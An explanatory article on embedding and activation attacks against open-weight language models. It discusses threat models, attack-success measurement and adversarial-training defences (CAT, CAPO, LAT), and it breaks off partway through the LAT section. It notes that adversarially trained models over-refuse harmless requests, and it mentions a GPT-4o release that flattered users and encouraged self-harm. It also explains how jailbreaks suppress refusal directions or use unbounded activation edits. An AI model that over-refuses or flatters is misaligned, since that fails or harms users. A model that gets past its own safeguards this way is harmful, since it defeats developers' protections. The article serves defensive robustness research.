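# Norm-bounded and unbounded attacks on the embeddings and activations of open-weight language models

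## Background: what a person who holds the weights can change

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Text enters the model as a list of vectors, which the model transforms layer by layer to compute its answer. A person who runs the model on their own machine can alter these vectors directly, without typing anything unusual. An embedding attack alters the input vectors or inserts new ones, while an activation attack alters the vectors that the layers compute. The size of an alteration is usually measured by its norm, which is the length of the vector that the attacker adds to the original.

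Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it against embedding attacks, and reports that it still refuses as long as no token's vector moves by more than 5% of its length. The developer then publishes the weights. What can the public conclude from this test about misuse of the model?

The 5% figure has a precedent in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, in which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B against changes capped at 5% of the average length of a token's vector, and three other models against caps of 7.5% or 10%. They wanted to approximate attacks written in text while using less compute. But someone who downloads the model can add a change of any size. The value of the developer's test therefore depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. To define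 one for this case, it helps to know where the vectors are in the model and who can access them.

### One prompt through a transformer

Llama-2-7B, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Norway?", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The model then looks up each token v in a table with one row per entry. The token's row is its embedding, E(v), a list of 4,096 numbers.

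A person who can only type text can put only these 32,000 vectors into the model, one per position. The space around them is continuous, so an embedding attack can feed in E(v) + δ instead of E(v), where δ is a change and ‖δ‖ is its norm, here the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each attacked token has its own δ, and defenders who set a limit on the norm normally apply it to each token separately. Xhonneux and colleagues do this, as does the more recent *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). An attacker can also append vectors that match no token. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) defines its embedding attack this way and puts no limit on the attack's size, which makes it unbounded.

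From the lookup onward, each position in the prompt has one running vector, h, which starts out as the embedding. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and every layer does two things to h. An attention block computes an update from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. A feed-forward network (MLP) then computes a second update from this position alone. Neither update replaces the vector. The layer adds both to it:

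$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta^{(\ell)}_{\text{MLP}}$$

Here ℓ is the layer number. The running vector is called the residual stream, a term later papers take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is any vector the model computes while it runs, and h denotes an activation in the residual stream. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the stream is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer pass information across layers and positions. That makes it an obvious place to interfere. An attacker who replaces h with h + δ at one layer adds δ to a sum that every later layer reads, directly at that position and through attention at the following positions.

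Before the attention block or the MLP computes anything, a normalisation layer rescales the copy of h that the block receives. The older kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and a learned offset to each entry. Llama models use a simpler kind, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced under the name RMSNorm. It drops the subtraction and the offset:

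$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}}$$

In this formula, d is the number of entries in h, γ is the list of learned multipliers, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If every multiplier is 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13). The next block therefore receives the direction of h but no information about its length, which matters a lot for very large changes. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid whose shape depends only on γ. The residual stream keeps its length because the rescaling applies only to the copy that the block receives.

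After the last layer, L, the model normalises h once more and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get one score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{Norm}(h^{(L)})\big)$$

A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The software appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. For the prompt about Norway, "Oslo" should rank near the top. Refusals are generated the same way, because the opening words of an apology have the highest probabilities after a dangerous request.

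### Refusal training and what it leaves in place

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is much shorter and uses examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that pairs harmful requests with refusals or ranks a refusal above a helpful answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting models as obeying benign requests and refusing harmful ones.

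This training makes an apology more likely after a certain kind of request, and it can do so without erasing any of the facts that a full answer would draw on. Many of those facts also help answer harmless questions in chemistry or medicine, so a developer who wants a useful model has a reason to keep them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially modify that knowledge afterwards. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction in the activations for recognising that a request is harmful and a separate one for refusing it. Some jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) suppress the refusal direction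 and leave the other in place. That result concerns the recognition of harm and not the withheld facts, but it suggests that refusal is a separate step that an attacker can remove.

A developer can filter a topic out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk, and another in which filtering as applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Where filtering works, no change to the activations, however large, can draw out the missing knowledge, so the attacker would have to supply it.

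### Three kinds of access

An ordinary user of a commercial model reaches it through an API, which accepts text and returns text. The provider runs the model, can filter its inputs and outputs, and can close the user's account. The user can swap one token for another, which selects a different row of the embedding table, and can adjust any decoding settings the provider offers, but cannot add a perturbation δ to the embeddings or activations.

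A second kind of access lies between the API and the download. A host might run the model on its own machines and let customers submit embeddings in place of text, or let them steer the model by adding chosen vectors to its activations to shift its behaviour. Because the host's software performs the addition, it can compute ‖δ‖ first and reject any request above the cap. These customers would then be unable to exceed the 5% limit used in the developer's test.

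The holder of the weights runs every step of the computation and can edit all of it.

| What the person can edit | API user | Customer of a host that exposes internals | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings | No | As far as the host permits | Yes |
| Activations | No | As far as the host permits | Yes |
| Decoding | Only the settings on offer | Only the settings on offer | Yes |
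| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Who can enforce a cap on ‖δ‖ | Nobody needs to | The host | Nobody |

The table simplifies a little, since some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API. It also omits safeguards outside the model. A developer can ship content filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. Arditi and colleagues note that the user can just as easily leave out the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The developer also cannot recall the model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote and whose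 existing copies OpenAI cannot withdraw.

So the developer's report covers only one row of the last column, and only the part of that row below 5%. A person who holds the weights can go past 5%, or can edit the activations or the weights instead of the embeddings. Other limits still apply, such as the price of hardware, the data an attack needs, and the attacker's wish for a useful answer.

### Attack success rate

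Nearly every result in this field comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which a grader judges the attack to have worked. For n requests P₁ to Pₙ with responses R₁ to Rₙ, and a grader J that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the requests on which the attacker got what they wanted, not the attempts that succeeded (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). It therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts per request. If a single attempt works with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, a number from one of the studies the paper re-examines, that probability is 98%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*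 (2026) lists three conventions for reporting the rate: the average over attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several variants of the attack. Someone who holds the weights can retry for the cost of running the hardware, so success on any of N attempts is often the realistic measure for them, provided they can recognise a good answer among the bad ones. Comparing an attack scored on a single attempt with one scored on hundreds does not show which is stronger.

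Graders also make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would report 33% for a model whose true rate is 5%. The error rates can also differ from one model to another and from one attack to another, so using the same grader throughout does not make a comparison fair.

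The crudest graders search a response for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if they find none. Schwinn and colleagues, who use such a grader alongside other measures, note that it marks a harmful answer as harmless if the answer contains an apology, and that it can mark nonsense as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, while the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, was off by only 0.01. The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, so an empty answer scores no better than a refusal.

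Later audits cast more doubt on trained classifiers and on language models used as graders. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that about one in six of the HarmBench classifier's "harmful" verdicts was wrong by human standards, while three small chat models prompted to grade missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), eight graders scored the same set of responses, and their success rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four established graders did little better than chance against human labels. However, people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any grader gets right, so the result describes performance on the hard cases.

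All the attacks in that audit worked through the prompt. Embedding and activation attacks may be even harder to grade accurately, because a large enough δ can make a model produce garbled text. Such text contains no refusal, so a grader that looks only for refusals would count it as a successful attack.

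## What a limit on perturbation size stands for

Limits like the developer's 5% come from research on image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture. For a picture x with n pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they tried to solve

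$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. In a sample of 64 pictures, an average distortion of about 0.0065 was enough to make the classifier AlexNet mislabel them, and a person could hardly see the difference. Szegedy and colleagues count these cases as errors because such a small change cannot alter what a picture shows.

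The size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes computed against a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made that network mislabel every digit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If each entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the total rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007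 shifts the total by about 10.5. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues also fixed the limit in advance instead of searching for the smallest change. They used the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single entry, and based the limit on the precision of the file format. A picture with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output because of them.

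### The ε-ball and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general training method. It starts from a perturbation set T(x), which contains every change that the attacker may make to the input x:

$$T(x)=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p\le \varepsilon\}$$

With p = 2, the altered inputs fill a ball of radius ε around x. With p = ∞ they fill a cube, though researchers call both an ε-ball. The developer then looks for weights θ that solve

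$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here y is the correct answer for x, 𝒟 is the distribution of examples, and the loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no permitted change can make the model answer that input incorrectly.

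Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{T(x)}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the length of the step. If the step takes δ outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point in the ball. With p = 2, the projection scales a δ of length 2ε down to length ε. With p = ∞, it clips each entry of δ to [−ε, ε].

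Only the projection enforces the cap. Schwinn and colleagues take similar signed gradient steps in their embedding attack but omit the projection.

The per-token cap that Xhonneux and colleagues use for language models corresponds to this set:

$$T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every token } i\}$$

They also change the aim of the inner search from finding any perturbation that moves the classifier away from the correct label, as in Mądry's version, to finding one that makes a particular harmful answer more likely.

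### Three jobs for a bound

A cap on ‖δ‖ can keep the correct answer unchanged, describe what an attacker can do, or reduce the compute needed for training by letting the capped perturbation stand in for a different attack. A cap that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for the others.

The early image papers capped perturbations mainly to keep the correct answer fixed. If x shows a cat and δ is tiny, x + δ still shows a cat, so a program can score the classifier's answer without a person looking at the altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as copying labels from nearby points. This method stops working once the cap, ε, is large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could label. Even at moderate sizes, the norm is a rough proxy for how visible a change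 is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they note that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large norm.

Some research on text makes the same assumption. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) mentions work on language models that uses only small changes because they should not alter the correct answer. That is reasonable when a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. But a chat model asked for a dangerous recipe should withhold it however the request reaches the model, so no limit on the size of the change is needed to keep the correct answer the same.

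Even for images, a small norm limit describes attackers poorly. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make changes that nobody can detect. Others may change an input visibly if they preserve its content, submit any input that looks genuine, or submit any input that carries a required payload. The least restricted can submit any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to stay undetectable and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

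A cap on ‖δ‖ is a poor description of what chat API customers can do, because they cannot add a δ to the embeddings but can rewrite the whole prompt. A person with a downloaded model is in Gilmer's least restricted group and can also edit the model.

The case for a cap is stronger when embedding attacks substitute for text attacks in training. Xhonneux and colleagues want to approximate text attacks that include strings of tokens added to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and a program cannot follow a gradient from one to the next. Embeddings are continuous, which makes the search far easier. Finding one bounded embedding attack took about 1/128 of the computation that an earlier training method used to find one text attack, and the full training run took 1/299 of the computation of the earlier method's run. The cap is a setting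 of the training method, not an assumption about attackers. The substitution has to be tested against text attacks, and the trained models resisted those much better.

| Job of the cap | Image classifier | Chat API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answer unchanged | Yes, if ε is small | Not needed for harmful requests | Not needed for harmful requests |
| Describes the attacker | Rarely | No, customers send text | No, nobody enforces it |
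| Stands in for another attack | Disputed | Yes, as far as tests with text confirm it | Only against attacks written in text |

The disputed entry goes back to the early work, which Gilmer and colleagues say hoped that solving the problem for small norms would help with other problems too. They report that the best solutions optimise the norm-bounded score directly and do not seem to carry over. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), however, cites later results in which robustness to bounded changes improved robustness to other kinds of change.

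### Why a bounded result does not limit someone with the weights

The argument about the developer's 5% test has three premises.

1. Robustness to every change inside a ball implies nothing about changes outside it.
2. A person who holds the weights can make changes outside the ball.
3. People judge misuse by what the model outputs, so the attack needs no bound to preserve the meaning of the input.

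The test result therefore does not limit what this person can do, though a larger change may or may not succeed. The point about outputs matters because without it a defender could reply that large changes do not count as attacks. For images that reply is often correct, since if a change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog".

**Robustness inside the ball.** Mangal and colleagues define a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x if

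$$\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x')=F(x)$$

The definition places no condition on any x′ farther than ε from x, so a model that refuses whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and complies whenever ‖δ‖ > ε would satisfy it.

A defender can grant this and still argue that robustness in real networks tends to extend beyond the changes used in training, and there is evidence for that. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes was also considerably resistant to changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained on small embedding changes also resisted attacks that add strings of text to the prompt, which fall outside the training set T(x) because they add new positions.

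But the same digit classifier shows how quickly robustness can end. It labelled 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper's main tests, with ε = 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just past that value. Gilmer and colleagues then altered only the background pixels, by any amount, and its accuracy fell to 0% although a person could still read the digits. Robustness to text attacks is also weak evidence of robustness to embedding edits, because text attacks reach only the points that correspond to real tokens. A defender who believes that robustness extends to larger embedding changes has to test them.

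The inference does work in the other direction. For any ε smaller than ε′,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon'} L$$

because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If the developer's model gives dangerous answers under changes of 5%, someone with no cap can get them too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accordingly describe the norm ball in image research as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for robustness. A developer can use a bounded test to discover that a model is unsafe to release, but a pass is not enough to show that it is safe.

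Someone who holds the weights can add a vector of any length to the embeddings or activations, but very large changes may ruin the output. If every change above some size produces gibberish, the attacker has to stay below that size even if no one enforces a limit.

This would be a real limit on useful output, but the developer would have to find by experiment where it begins. It might begin at 5% or at 500%, and it might depend more on the direction of δ than on its length. Guessing is risky because a network in Szegedy's digit experiments withstood large random noise but failed completely under much smaller chosen changes. Rando and colleagues add that attackers on language models need not preserve the model's general abilities as long as they get the harmful information, so an attacker could accept a change that leaves the model unable to write good poetry. They also count fine-tuning and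 pruning (deleting parts of a network) among attackers' methods, and a norm limit on the input does not restrict either.

Rando and colleagues explain why image research needed a bound and jailbreak research has no natural equivalent. Whether the label "cat" is an error depends on the picture, but a model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input. The attacker can read the answer and tell whether it is useful without measuring δ. If a huge δ garbles the request and the model answers a different question, the attack has failed.

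The same paper raises the difficulty that inputs sometimes do matter. If a model repeats a harmful text because a user asked it to, this reveals no meaningful new weakness. An embedding attack could do something similar less visibly, because a long enough search may store the words of the answer in δ. A cap on the size of δ would seem to help by leaving less room for such content.

However, a perturbation with a small norm can still encode a lot of information in a vector of 4,096 numbers if the model is sensitive to small differences. The objection is still that the output may have no value to the attacker, who gains nothing by getting back a recipe they had to supply. Researchers can test this directly by checking whether the answer contains facts that the attack did not supply.

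Dropping the norm avoids a crude measure of the input, but it makes the result depend on a fallible measure of the output. Mangal and colleagues defend norms partly because nobody can formally specify when two pictures mean the same thing. If researchers used a second network to decide, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Rando and colleagues note that the models that grade answers for harm make mistakes and can be attacked too.

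The rest of the defence by Mangal and colleagues is compatible with the argument above. They call robustness to bounded changes a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and they argue that the methods for studying it extend to other changes. For example, rotating a picture may change its pixel values greatly, but researchers can bound the angle of rotation instead. They also prefer certificates, mathematical proofs that no change within ε alters the answer, to tests against known attacks, because a certificate also rules out future attacks within that bound. They acknowledge that this guarantee is local, and their theorem about accuracy under attack covers only norm-bounded attackers. The theorem also assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart, so it depends on the bound keeping the correct answer fixed.

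### Bounds that a host or the arithmetic enforces

A cap sometimes describes what can happen to a model. The clearest case is a host that lets customers change the model's internals but rejects changes above the cap, or shrinks them to the permitted length with the same projection that PGD uses. A developer's test under that cap then covers the changes those customers can make.

The host would have to enforce exactly the cap that the developer tested. If a customer submits a finished vector e instead of a change δ, the host must pick a reference point, such as the nearest row of the embedding table, before it can measure δ. If the cap ε applies to each token separately, a customer who alters 100 tokens can make a combined change with an ℓ2 length of √100 · ε = 10ε. A cap on activations also has to be set relative to their size. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against changes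 of fixed size in the hidden layers, networks with unbounded activations learned to make them very large, so the changes became small by comparison.

The host must also assume that some customers will search harder for attacks than the developer did. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that looked robust when first published but proved weaker when other researchers attacked them under the same rules. A certificate would remove this worry, which testing with PGD only reduces.

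Accidental drift is a second case, and here a bounded result is useful even for a downloaded model. To fit a model on a smaller graphics card, a user may store its numbers at lower precision, a step known as quantisation. Different hardware also rounds intermediate results differently. If the software rounds each of an activation's 4,096 entries to a grid with spacing s, no entry moves by more than s/2, and the whole vector moves by at most

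$$\frac{s}{2}\sqrt{4096}=32s$$

This is the language-model version of the 8-bit argument for pictures. If 32s is below the ε of a certificate for that activation, this rounding cannot change the certified behaviour. The check is harder when the user rounds the weights, because every layer then adds its own errors to those from earlier layers, and someone has to measure or bound the total error. A worst-case result is at least cautious, because rounding errors are not chosen to do the most damage. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that random zero-mean noise often has almost no effect.

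The 5% test could thus give some reassurance to an honest user who compresses the developer's model, but it gives none about a user who is trying to break the model.

### What an unbounded attack may still limit

An attack with no cap on ‖δ‖ can still be narrow in other ways, and two unbounded attacks can differ enormously in strength.

Attacks differ in how many positions they change. In Llama-2-7B, an attacker who controls one embedding chooses 4,096 numbers, and one who controls ten chooses 40,960. An attack on activations can also act at several layers. Changing the residual stream at ten prompt positions after each of the 32 layers means setting about 1.3 million numbers. If the attacker also changes the stream for each of 500 generated tokens, the count rises to about 67 million. In many activation attacks, the attacker chooses far fewer numbers, for instance by adding one fixed vector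 everywhere, so a report of an attack should include both where it acts and how many numbers the attacker can choose.

The attack may also have to serve one request or many. Let Sᵢ(δ) be 1 if the change δ works on request i, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i} S_i(\delta_i)$$

The left side is the best result for a universal attack, which uses the same change on all N requests, and the right side is the best result for individual attacks, which can use a different change for each request. An attacker with a single question needs only an individual attack, which is easier. An attacker who wants to make a reusable tool for others needs a universal attack, preferably one that works on requests it was not optimised for.

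Giving an attacker more freedom can make a successful attack harder to find, even though the attacker doesn't have to use that freedom. When Schwinn and colleagues used more appended vectors in their universal attack on the model Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2%. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a model appears more robust to a strictly stronger attacker, and they take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The lower figure for Vicuna is therefore better explained by weak optimisation than by extra robustness in the model.

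None of these counts includes the attacker's effort. Mądry and colleagues compare their approach with cryptography, which limits attackers by how much computation they can do. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies that kind of limit to language models by measuring attacks in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations they need. Unlike a cap on ‖δ‖, a limit on computation still applies after someone has downloaded the weights.

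## Defences trained against small changes to embeddings and activations

Researchers also began to train chat models against small changes to their embeddings to save computation. Earlier adversarial training used attacks written in text, and the first version that clearly made language models more robust was R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024. R2D2 trains against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string by testing hundreds of token swaps at every step. On one A100 graphics card, R2D2 took about 26 minutes for one update of a 7-billion-parameter model. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 3.2 seconds because they attacked the embeddings instead, although their batches were a quarter of the size.

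R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation as CAPO, one of the two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues developed, and about 708 times as much as CAT, the other.

### How CAT and CAPO work

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), each harmful training example has three parts: a request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. The safe answer is always the same one-line apology.

In each round of training, the program first takes ten gradient steps that change the embeddings of the request so that ŷ becomes more probable. The cap ε on each token's change uses the ℓ2 norm. The program then keeps the resulting change δ in place and adjusts the weights to reduce

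$$L_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where f_θ gives the probability of an answer under the weights θ. The toward loss falls when the apology becomes more probable under attack, and the away loss falls when the harmful answer becomes less probable. The utility loss uses ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) with no attack, seven for every harmful example. Mazeika and colleagues had found that a model trained without this term can end up refusing everything.

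The away loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of ŷ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ reduces the loss by another 23, although the model would almost never have produced that exact answer even before the cut. In early experiments this term tended to dominate training, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold below which further reductions are given almost no weight.

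CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) does without the utility data. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, θ₀, which receives the request without the attack:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

h measures how much more strongly the attacked model favours the apology over the harmful answer than the original model did. With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the apology's probability to the harmful answer's should grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss rises when h is above or below the target, which keeps the model close to the original.

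### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and CAPO to the two smallest. They tested the models on the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set, mainly using GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request. All three attacks produce text that an API customer could type in.

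| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 38.9 → 37.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 69.4 → 67.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 69.4 → 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 50.7 |
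| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 60.3 → 56.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 43.2 → 43.0 |
| Zephyr trained with R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 61.7 |

The attack columns give success rates in per cent, before and after training. (The paper's results table labels the Zephyr row CAPO, but the text and the list of settings both indicate CAT. For R2D2 under PAIR, the text gives 40% where the table gives 60%.)

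The improvement against GCG and AutoDAN is large and appears in every model. The improvement against PAIR is less consistent. Its rewritten requests still worked on Mistral 77.5% of the time, and on the CAT version of Phi-3 as often as before. The sample is also only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would score 0 out of 40 about one time in twenty.

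The improvement does seem to come from the attack during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without perturbing the embeddings, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. When they used a single attack step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could replace GCG in testing. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, so this is weak support for using one attack to predict the other in general.

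Standard benchmarks miss part of the loss in usefulness. Researchers normally run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, but use the template in refusal tests. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in the template, the original Zephyr refused none of them, the CAT version 217 and the R2D2 version 308. The R2D2 model also answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands like those in HarmBench. It refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely. Some of its apparent robustness therefore came from reacting to the style of the training requests. Models trained with CAT and CAPO mostly did better on this test, though the CAT version of Phi-3 answered only 65%.

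### Training on changes to the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against changes to its activations rather than its embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed to protect models against failures that nobody had found before release. Many different inputs could trigger such a failure, too many to search for one by one. The researchers reasoned that a change to the activations might set off the same internal process as one of these inputs, without anyone having to find the input.

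The attack is untargeted, meaning that it looks for a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the correct answer as improbable as possible, without favouring any particular wrong one. The defence adds this δ to the residual stream at a single layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The attack also clips every altered activation to the range that occurs in the current batch, to avoid values the model never uses.

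Casper and colleagues state that they are not defending against an attacker who can reach the activations. They tested whether training on clean data would remove trojans (hidden triggers they had planted in the models) and whether the models resisted kinds of attack absent from training, but they did not test jailbreaks. On images, latent adversarial training (LAT) clearly beat adversarial training on the inputs. On a text classifier, its advantage was about one per cent on their combined measure of accuracy and robustness. With Llama-2-7B, LAT was better at removing trojans with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of either method strengthened a trojan.

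Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, using a targeted attack. If h stands for the activations on the request, the attack and the defence minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(\hat y\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(y\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(\hat y\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

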